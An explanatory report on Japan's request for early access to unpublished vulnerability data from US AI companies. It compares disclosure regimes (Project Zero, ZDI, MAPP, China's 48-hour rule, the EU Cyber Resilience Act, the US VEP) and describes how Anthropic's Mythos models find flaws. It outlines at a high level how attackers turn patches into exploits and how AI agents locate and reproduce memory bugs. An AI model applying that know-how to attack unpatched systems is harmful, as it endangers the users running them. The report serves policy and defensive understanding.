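# Japan's request for early access to software vulnerability data from US AI companies

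## What a software vulnerability is, and who learns of it first

In early November 2026, news outlets reported that the Japanese government wanted US AI companies to give it early access to data on software vulnerabilities, so that it would learn of flaws in programs before the public did. The request came during a surge in cyberattacks, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Japan announced an emergency package of cybersecurity measures on 6 November, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

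A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on a machine without a password. Any moderately complex program contains some, most of them undiscovered. The company or volunteer group that looks after a program, called its maintainer, fixes a flaw by issuing a software update called a patch. A flaw that has no patch yet is called a zero-day.

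In the Japanese request, "vulnerability data" means information about flaws that someone has found but not yet published. A government that receives this data gets the results of someone else's search, on software that someone else chose. If it were instead allowed to use an AI model that is good at finding flaws, it could choose which software to search but would have to do the searching itself.

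### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that an overlong login request gets past the password check in a remote-access program, which a company's staff use to log in from home. As far as the researcher can tell, no one else knows, but an attacker may have found the same flaw a month earlier, and there is usually no way to check. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, gives this as part of its defense of its rules. It cannot tell whether an attacker already had a given flaw, but attackers and researchers find the same flaws often enough that it plans for this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no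 figure.

The researcher now reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes only after a fix or a deadline. The report describes the flaw in technical detail, often with a small program that demonstrates it. The maintainer's engineers confirm the flaw by reproducing it, work out which versions have it, and write and test a patch. Those engineers now know about the flaw, as possibly do a public body that passes messages between the two sides and other manufacturers whose products contain the same code. They are under embargo, which means they have agreed not to publish for the time being. The firms that use the remote-access program don't yet know about the flaw. If an attacker does have it, the attacker has an advantage during this period, because no patch exists and hardly anyone knows what an attack would look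 like.

Then the maintainer releases the patch, usually with an advisory, which lists the affected versions and the severity of the flaw. The flaw also gets a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. CVE-2023-24033, for example, is one of four numbers for a group of flaws that Project Zero found in Exynos phone modems. The number is a label that software makers, scanning tools and hospital IT departments can all use to identify the same flaw.

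A patch protects users only once they install it, and it may have to pass through other companies before it reaches them. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip manufacturer has fixed its driver but the phone manufacturer that builds the driver into its own product has not yet taken up the fix, so the phone's owner has nothing to install. Security people use "patch gap" alone for the later delay between an update's release and its installation.

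### Why a patch gives the flaw away

A patch changes a program, and anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them. In the remote-access example, the new version adds a check on the length of the login request. An attacker who spots this check knows where the old program fails, and only needs to build a request that the check would reject and send it to machines still running the old version. With open-source software, anyone can read the changed lines. With other software, the attacker has to work backwards from machine code, which is harder but routine. Google Project Zero found that attackers quickly work out the full details this way even when the finder and the maintainer withhold them, and it treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw.

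Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models now let attackers turn a patch into an attack so fast that zero time between the two is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The danger before a patch is released therefore comes from the few attackers who found the flaw themselves or obtained it from someone, while after release any competent attacker can exploit it against users who have not yet updated.

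Many organisations will not have updated. Someone first has to find out which machines run the program, test the update alongside everything else on them and agree a time to take the service down. In complex corporate networks this can take days or weeks, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). Some patches are also faulty, and Zero Day Initiative's *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* complains that vendors re-release them and customers have to apply them again at their own expense. An IT department that has had this happen a few times has some reason to wait for others to install a patch first, though waiting looks much worse if Silvanovich is right about the speed of attackers.

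### Embargoes and deadlines

The argument for an embargo is that publishing a flaw before a patch exists tells attackers about it while users can do little. On this view, the maintainer should decide when to publish, since only the maintainer knows when the patch will be ready. Project Zero's researchers worked this way for over a decade before giving it up. Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. An open-ended embargo removes most of the pressure on the maintainer while attackers keep searching, so the team began to set a publication date for each report, whether or not the maintainer had finished by then.

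By July 2025, maintainers had met the deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero counted. It published the other 95 before a patch was available to users. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, with no comparison group, and maintainers probably respond faster to Google than to an unknown researcher. Still, the contrast with the earlier decade is large.

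Several of the main finders have since tightened their rules or announced they will. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company TrendAI that acquires flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, once allowed vendors 180 days. Its *Disclosure Policy* now allows 120.

| Finder | Normal deadline, early December 2026 | Special cases and announced changes |
|---|---|---|
| Silvanovich, for Project Zero | 90 days from the report | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
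| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days from the report | 30, 60 or 90 days if the flaw results from a faulty patch |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |

The finders disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch is out. Project Zero used to wait 30 days so that people could install the fix. It dropped the wait on 13 November 2026, arguing that attackers read the patch anyway and that the delay only creates a false sense of secrecy. If a maintainer ships a patch on day 85, users now have five days to install it before the details are published, instead of 30. Anthropic still waits, but has cut the period from 45 days to 30. The wait probably still protects some users if some attackers are lazy or less well equipped, but it protects no one if patches reveal everything at once. Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic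 offers data that would settle this.

Finders also differ in what they do when a deadline passes without a patch. Project Zero publishes its technical report. If the vendor is unresponsive or cannot reasonably explain the delay, the Zero Day Initiative publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. Project Zero used to argue that its practice hardly helps attackers, because turning one of its reports into a real attack takes considerable extra work, and anyone able to do that work could find other flaws. That argument was fair when a shortage of skilled labour limited attacks, but AI has weakened it. Project Zero now partly concedes the risk. Silvanovich explains that its new schedule shortens the deadline in stages because vendors warned that a sudden cut would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands.

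Some software cannot keep to such a timetable. Anthropic exempts flaws in software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, and negotiates a date with the vendor instead. It allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

Organisations that run vulnerable software sometimes ask Google Project Zero for its reports while they are still under embargo, and it refuses by default. Project Zero says that, in its experience, sharing reports early increases the risk of leaks, slows patch releases and leads to inconsistent criteria for who is included. These concerns apply directly to any government that asks for early access. Project Zero gives no cases or counts, so readers can't judge how large these problems are.

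### What "vulnerability data" can mean

A government that asks for vulnerability data could be asking for any of several things, and they differ greatly in how useful they are and in how much harm a leak would do. From least to most sensitive:

1. **A warning that a patch is coming.** The recipient can keep staff on call and not much else. The Zero Day Initiative publishes a list of this kind. 三村 (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative(ZDI)、未公開の脆弱性699件を「Upcoming Advisories」に掲載*, counted 699 unpublished flaws on it on 16 September 2026, with the vendor's name, a severity score, the date of the report and a planned publication date, but in most cases no product name or CVE number. Entries for ASUS and NVIDIA had the maximum score of 10.0. Even that, 三村 cautions, does not show that an attacker could reach the flaw from the internet or that anyone is using it.

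2. **The name of the affected product.** Now the recipient can find out where it runs the product and who depends on it. In July 2025 Project Zero began to publish the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", since everybody knows that complex software has flaws. That was easier to say before an attacker could set a capable model to search the named product.

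3. **A workaround.** This is a change of settings, or a filter on incoming traffic, that blocks the attack and leaves the flaw in place. For the remote-access program it might be to refuse logins from outside the country, or to switch the service off. With a workaround the recipient can protect itself before there is a patch. But an instruction to disable one feature also gives a strong hint about where the flaw is. The Zero Day Initiative may send protective filters to TrendAI's customers at the same moment as it notifies the vendor, so a private form of early notice already exists for those who pay for it.

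4. **Full technical details.** These cover where the fault is and what sets it off. A defender can use them to test its own systems, write rules that detect an attack and search old logs for signs of one. An attacker gets nearly everything needed.

5. **Working attack code.** A defender can run it to see whether a workaround holds. So can anyone else who gets hold of it, against any machine without the patch. The demonstration programs that finders send to maintainers usually fall short of this: Google Project Zero says that almost all of its own would need substantial further development before they could serve in a real attack.

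### The Japanese bodies that handle flaws

Four organisations recur in Japan's dealings with the AI companies, including the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) and the Japan AI Safety Institute. The NCO coordinates cybersecurity across the government and is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. In May 2026, its senior officials attended the meeting at which ministries adopted an earlier package of measures, described in *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. Under that package, the government would ask software sellers to fix flaws and develop patches. The Japan AI Safety Institute studies and promotes methods and standards for evaluating whether AI is safe, and assists the government with research, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

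The other two handle reports of flaws day to day. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the industry ministry, receives reports from people who find flaws. JPCERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, takes the reports about software products and contacts the developers. IPA and JPCERT/CC have divided the work this way since 2004, under a notice from the ministry. IPA's *Information Security Early Warning Partnership* sets out the procedure for software in wide use in Japan and for websites with a mainly Japanese audience.

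When JPCERT/CC tells a developer about a flaw, the developer checks it, reports back and agrees a publication date with JPCERT/CC. The date is normally 45 days after JPCERT/CC first tried to contact the developer, but it can be later if necessary. On that date the flaw and its remedy appear on Japan Vulnerability Notes, a website that IPA and JPCERT/CC run together. If the developer and JPCERT/CC cannot agree, a committee reviews the case and the flaw may become public anyway. A finder who has waited a year may ask IPA to lift its request to keep the flaw secret. If the flaw is in a website, IPA contacts the operator directly and expects a repair within about three months, and the operator does not have to publish anything.

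Until a vulnerability is published, everyone involved has to keep information about it from unrelated third parties. IPA's *Enhancing information security* defines this information as technical details, methods of verification and methods of attack. However, a developer that wants to warn its own users before publication can arrange this with JPCERT/CC.

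## 2004 to 2026: earlier schemes for telling governments and chosen companies first

IPA, a Japanese government agency, has received reports of unpublished software flaws through the Information Security Early Warning Partnership since July 2004, according to an IPA study-group report. Microsoft gives security companies early information about its patches, and China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Since September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using.

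### Who hears early in Japan

After JPCERT/CC passes a report from IPA to the developer, the flaw normally stays secret for 45 days. During that time, apparently, neither power companies nor the ministry that oversees them would usually learn of it. IPA's *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップの紹介*, an overview of the procedure, names finders, developers and website operators as the parties that IPA and JPCERT/CC work with, and everyone involved must keep the details from unrelated third parties. A power company might still hear early as a customer if the developer arranges with JPCERT/CC to warn its users. It is less clear whether the industry ministry, to which IPA answers, counts as an unrelated third party.

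The scheme's requests to finders and developers are recommendations. Six bodies, four of them industry associations, put their names to the full guideline, IPA's *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップガイドライン* (2022). A finder needs to report to only one address, and a developer gets a private warning and time to write a patch. The disadvantage is that organisations running the software can't prepare for a flaw they haven't heard of.

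The scheme is now probably weakest at handling large numbers of reports. In July 2026 slides published by the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA, 2026), a speaker giving a personal view warned that AI could find more serious flaws than IPA and JPCERT/CC can process by hand, and that both might stop functioning. Software makers in Japan are already badly short of people who handle flaws, and their customers would receive many fixes at about the same time. The speaker also expected searches to begin with software that dominates in the US and Europe, so programs specific to Japan might have to wait. These are predictions, and the slides give no sign that the scheme has broken down so far.

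### Microsoft's head start for security companies

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday a month. Under the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells selected security companies about the flaws beforehand, so that they can build filters that block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the patch. Partners get technical details and sometimes code that demonstrates a flaw. Microsoft now sorts them into four tiers:

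| Tier | Notice before the monthly patches | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners whose national law makes them report flaws; they get general information only |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such legal duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections well |
| Validate | By invitation; no lead time given | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

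Microsoft's description contradicts itself on whether an ordinary newcomer starts at six hours or at 24.

A partner must sign a non-disclosure agreement, disclose any duty it has to report flaws to others, and build its own protections from the data. It cannot sell tools for attacking networks, including those used for penetration tests (authorized simulated attacks). Ten days after each release it must send Microsoft feedback, and at 30 days it must report which flaws it covered and what its products detected. Microsoft can suspend or expel a partner that doesn't meet these conditions.

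Only sellers of commercial security products qualify for MAPP. Microsoft offers national response teams a separate programme, MAPP for Responders, which provides lists of malicious web addresses and known clean files but not the same early access. The choice is defensible because a security company can send a filter to all its customers within hours, while a government office usually has to persuade other organisations to act. Microsoft's description includes no count of the attacks that the filters stopped, so the benefit is hard to measure.

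### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The best-known suspicion of a leak from MAPP concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. The researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking contest in May 2025. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said MAPP members were notified on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis dated the first attacks to 7 July or earlier. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but attackers got around it and the company had to issue a stronger one.

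The notice dates fit the tiers of the time. An older Microsoft description gives the entry level 24 hours' notice and the ANS tier five days, which matches the notices of 7 July and 3 July. The notice of 24 June, two weeks ahead, presumably went to the invited partners. So the attacks began by the day the entry-level partners received the details.

That hints at a leak, and it led several experts to suspect one, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. But there are other explanations. Anyone who followed the contest in May knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw and could have looked for it. Attackers could also study the patch once it was out, so only the earliest attacks need a special explanation. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. Its spokesman, David Cuddy, would not comment on the findings and spoke only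 of "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. How the attackers learned of the flaw remains unknown.

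MAPP had drawn suspicion before. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. Claims Journal also reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange mail servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. The 2012 case is the most definite of the three because Microsoft named a company and a breach of contract.

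In July 2025 Microsoft restricted partners in countries that make them report flaws to their governments. At least a dozen Chinese companies, which had been getting at least 24 hours' notice, lost access to the demonstration code and would receive only a general written description at the same time as the public patch. The current rules give them general information six hours before the patch. Dakota Cary, who studies China at the security company SentinelOne, called the restriction a "fantastic change", because Chinese partners have to respond to their government's incentives. There is reason to agree even if the SharePoint leak did not happen, because a company that must report vulnerabilities to its government cannot easily promise Microsoft secrecy.

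### China's 48-hour rule

The law behind that worry dates from July 2021 and took effect that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, sets out its terms. A company that does business in China must report any flaw in a product it makes or uses to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release demonstration code or exaggerate a flaw's severity. The ministry therefore knows about a flaw before the public does, for as long as the maintainer takes to patch it. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software.

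The rule requires the ministry to pass reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national response centre, whose job is largely defensive. But CNCERT/CC shares its own database with technical partners, including a known contractor of the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso established this path from official rules and membership lists, but did not trace an individual report along it to an attack.

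Cary and Del Rosso infer that intelligence services use the reports, and some of their inferences are strong. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in a different database, run by the Ministry of State Security, and concluded that the ministry had probably held back serious flaws for its hackers. The database's operators then removed its historical data from the website. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rule a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

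They also found that CNCERT/CC's published reports of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, fell from a few hundred a year between 2018 and 2020 to ten in 2022. They suggest that CNCERT/CC may now wait for patches before it publishes, or that the industry ministry may collect reports without passing them to the manufacturers, which would be much worse. One foreign manufacturer told them that it reported flaws in its own products and received no reports in return, while reports from China about its products dropped sharply.

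The intelligence ministry also receives software flaws from a source that does not depend on the 2021 rule. Its database has 151 partner companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must together submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The number they actually submit may differ.

Cary and Del Rosso also make a defensive case for China's system. If Chinese security companies can read everything in the industry ministry's database, they can write rules to detect an attack before any patch exists. That would give them a considerable advantage over US security companies, which usually learn of a flaw when it gets a public number or when attackers use it on a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the Chinese companies have this access.

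They nevertheless advise the US against copying the rule. The US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks, they argue, and flaws reported in 2018 and 2019 took only nine days on average to patch, which leaves an agency little time to act. A central database would also attract foreign spies. They want officials to press for faster publication instead, so that every security company can update its defences at once. The argument depends heavily on that nine-day average. When a repair takes months, early notice helps a defender more, but a leaked report also stays useful to an attacker for longer.

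Others worried about how the Chinese rule would affect the people who find flaws. According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), the rule could either send reports to the ministry much earlier than usual or discourage coordinated disclosure altogether. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, raised a concern about Western platforms that pay researchers for reports. If such a platform obeyed the rule so that it could keep its Chinese researchers, it would have to give the ministry their findings about non-Chinese companies too.

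### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union imposed a narrower duty in its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software. Manufacturers have to report a flaw only once they learn that an attacker is using it. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the same day.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks. Within 72 hours, it must add the general nature of the flaw and the steps that it has taken and that users can take. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or workaround becoming available. These are maximum times, and the Act sets no minimum wait before the public is told. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users of the flaw and, where necessary, of a remedy, so an agency may learn of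 the flaw only shortly before they do.

The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to one national response team, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes decisions about its products' security. That team forwards it without delay to the teams of other member states where the product is sold. Most of the EU's national teams could therefore learn of an unpatched flaw in a popular product within days.

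This was the main complaint in an open letter of October 2023, while the law was still a draft. EFF, a US digital-rights group, counted 56 signatories, from organisations that included Google and Panasonic. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) argued that dozens of agencies would hold a live database of unpatched flaws and be unable to use it to protect anyone. The signatories warned that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists, and that researchers might report less if every report set off a round of government notices. They wanted the duty to begin within 72 hours after a fix became public.

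Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed the first team to delay forwarding in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists these cases. The team may wait if the manufacturer expects a remedy within 72 hours, if the report alone would let someone build an attack, if a partial version is enough for the other teams to protect themselves, or if it is mediating a coordinated disclosure. In each case, the team must also judge that the danger of sharing outweighs the benefit and that limits on further sharing would not solve the problem.

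The European Commission also allows for teams that may not keep reports secret. The national team that first receives a report may withhold it from another team that has suffered a breach, or whose capabilities it has good reason to think inadequate, until that team has dealt with the problem. The Commission lists reliance on outdated or vulnerable software as one possible shortcoming. It considers sharing usually preferable, because national teams can then see what is happening in their territory and take protective measures.

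The letter's objection is weaker against this law than against China's. At least one attacker already has each flaw that the EU duty covers, so a leak would only add more attackers. The narrow scope also limits what an agency can learn. The duty falls on the manufacturer, whoever found the flaw, and it does not cover a flaw that an AI company discovers but nobody exploits. The Act lets anyone report such a flaw voluntarily, but ENISA plans to add voluntary reports to the website only in a later phase, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). For now, manufacturers type each notification into a web form. Reporting began less than three months ago, so it is too early to tell whether the reports prevent attacks or whether they leak.

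### When a state may keep the flaw

A government agency that learns of a software flaw can help get it fixed, or keep it secret and use it to spy on someone who runs the software. The US has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the competing interests of government departments. Intelligence agencies may want to keep a flaw secret so they can get into a foreign network, while departments with protective duties want it fixed in American hospitals and banks. The Equities Review Board weighs these interests and decides whether to tell the vendor or restrict the information.

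The White House defended the arrangement when it published the unclassified parts of the VEP's charter, which Lawfare's *Document* reproduces. It argued that standard criteria and a named board make the decisions more accountable, and that agencies with protective missions take part. The arrangement is clearly better than leaving the choice to the agency that wants to use the flaw.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the board decides. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Of these, 29 were first submissions and ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so the government had probably held some of the ten for a year or more. ODNI does not know how many of the 39 were patched. The number of flaws submitted for review goes into a classified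 report, so the public cannot work out what share the government keeps. Loopholes in the process also let some flaws bypass the board, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

The VEP is relevant to early notice because a report detailed enough to help defenders may also be detailed enough to help attackers. A company that shares one with a government has to consider which agencies will see it and what they may do with it. A 2024 interview in The World about *Sleight of hand* gives an American equivalent of the Chinese arrangement: companies would have to report their flaws to CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, and the CIA and the NSA would have access to the reports as CISA's partners on the database.

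Microsoft contractually forbids MAPP partners from taking part in attacks. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted the EU law to prohibit agencies from using or sharing reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The European Union did require strict security and need-to-know handling for flaws that have no remedy yet, but the law's reporting articles contain no such prohibition.

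## Since April 2026: AI companies hold large numbers of unpublished flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had spent several weeks using to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them on its own and had also worked out attacks for many of them.

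Anthropic holds this data partly because of how it tests its models. It used to measure hacking ability with benchmarks, some of which test whether a model can reproduce flaws that are already public. Mythos Preview got close to the top score on most of these, and a good result on a known flaw may only mean that the model memorised it from its training text. So Anthropic's security testers, the Frontier Red Team, had the model look for zero-days, flaws in real software that no one had reported and that it therefore couldn't have memorised. Each time the model finds one in such a test, the company holds another unpublished flaw.

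Other developers will probably end up in the same position. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its security skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A company whose models get better at programming should therefore expect them to get better at finding flaws, whether or not it intends this. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

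The best-known early find was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. It had been in the code for 27 years, despite many human reviews. Anthropic could describe it because OpenBSD's developers had patched it, but almost all the other potential flaws were still secret. Fewer than 1% had complete patches in April, according to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), and Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the thousands its reviewers had confirmed.

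### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies that run or build critical systems and to some open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to begin securing the most important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available.

How much the delay helped depends on how quickly maintainers released patches, and they were slow at first. By 22 May, six weeks after the announcement, they had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. A general release in April still seems clearly worse, because anyone could have searched the same programs while practically all of these flaws were unpatched. Anthropic began to loosen the restriction in June, when it gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including Japan, according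 to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. In August it added the successor model, Mythos 5, to its Claude Security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Members get the use of the model. Membership does not come with a copy of the flaws that Anthropic found in its own searches.

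### How a model searches for flaws

A large program has thousands of files, so in Anthropic's April work the model first ranked them by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then ran as agents, each searching a different file, which kept them from all reporting the same obvious mistake.

An agent then reads its file and looks for a place where the code assumes something that an attacker could make false. One example is CVE-2026-6772, a flaw that Anthropic has since published. It was in NSS, a library that programs use to set up encrypted connections. Two computers opening such a connection exchange a list of optional features, called extensions. NSS had reserved room for 22 of them, but there could be 23, in which case it wrote the last one into memory that belonged to something else. A person could find this mistake by counting carefully, but few people would check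 every count in a library of that size.

At this stage the agent only suspects a flaw. To test for it, the agent builds the program in an isolated environment and feeds it the input that should trigger the flaw. In the NSS case that would mean opening a connection with 23 extensions. If the program crashes or overwrites memory, the agent has an input that anyone can use to reproduce the flaw. If nothing happens, either the suspicion was wrong or another part of the program blocks the input first.

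Another agent then filters the findings. In April this was a final copy of Mythos Preview, which confirmed that each flaw was real and mattered. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls each remaining finding a candidate, meaning a distinct crash or hypothesis about a flaw, before any human check. Duplicates are hard to remove because one mistake can cause crashes in several places. In November Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had already reported duplicated others, which lowered three of its published totals.

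In the last step, people review the candidates. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce them, judge whether each is a real flaw and how severe it is, and write the report for the maintainer. The firms start with the candidates that look critical or severe.

### Candidates, confirmed flaws and patches

The search slows down at this last step. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software, which shows that the models have proposed far more flaws than people have dealt with.

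| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed by people | Confirmed | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | "thousands" | not given | not given | not given | under 1% of candidates |
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 October | over 29,000 | about 6,000 | not given | not given | not given |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. The 1,596 reports went to 281 open-source projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and by November the number of projects had reached 680. The October and November candidate counts may not cover the same period. Anthropic described October's 29,000 as six months' work, while the November total goes back a full year, so the increase could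 be smaller than it looks.

Between 22 May and 2 November, the models added about 91 candidates a day, and outside reviewers examined about 27. The number of candidates that no outside reviewer had examined grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At their average pace, reviewers would need more than three years to clear this backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

The 31,590 candidates are probably not all real flaws. Reviewers confirmed 94% of those they examined, but they started with the ones that looked most serious, and a smaller share of the rest may be real. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because no attacker could normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

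By that measure, maintainers are the second bottleneck. They had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, while the share of reports they had answered fell from 91% to 71%. This fall may be partly due to a change in what Anthropic sends, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November had gone out without an independent check. But maintainers are also receiving far more reports from everyone. The CVE catalogue had 88,601 new entries for 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, adds that a large share go to projects where mostly unpaid volunteers check the reports and write the fixes.

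Some of the companies that cause this work are helping to pay for it. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to help maintainers sort and fix the incoming reports. The Atlantic Council called the grants "a genuine start". In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million fund for open-source security. The money can pay for reviewers' time fairly quickly, but it is less clear that it can secure people who know a particular old library well enough to change it safely.

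Anthropic holds flaws at several stages. In early November it had reported about 4,460 that, to its knowledge, no one had patched, though some of those will turn out to be false alarms. The outside firms had also confirmed 6,009 flaws but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates, and others may have been reported by the direct route, so the number still unreported is hard to estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Even the maintainers apparently don't know about these flaws, so a government that received them would learn of them before the people who could fix them.

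Outsiders can see that a flaw exists without learning where it is. Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report, 7,349 of them in early November. Each entry starts as a hash, a short string that a computer derives from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not altered the text. Anthropic adds the severity once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name only when the period of secrecy ends. A government therefore learns even less from the ledger than from the Zero Day Initiative's list of upcoming advisories, which names the vendor.

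### OSS Scanner: reports that no person has checked

On 8 October Anthropic offered maintainers a way to bypass its review queue. OSS Scanner is a free service that searches the code of open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, and emails them what the models find. Agents check the findings before they are sent, but no person does. Each report explains the flaw and how to reproduce it and, where possible, includes the change that introduced it and a suggested patch. Maintainers supply build instructions so that the models can run their program, and can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile. Nine projects, including Bitcoin's main software and NSS, had joined two days after the launch, according to Cornelißen's article *OSS Scanner* (2026), published on a German site about AI.

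The evidence on the quality of the reports is favorable. Penetration testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version, spread over 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicated known flaws, and one was wrong. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, counted two invalid reports among 74. Five of the 74 received CVE numbers. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the AI reports of 18 months earlier were "appalling" but the recent ones were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports that included a working attack, because an engineer can run it to confirm immediately that the flaw is real.

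Teams like these benefit by getting the findings sooner. Leaving a flaw in Anthropic's queue protects no one, and someone using another model may find it in the meantime. Before the service existed, maintainers had been asking for the raw findings, and Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 such reports. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 because Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had presumably spent some time on those duplicates.

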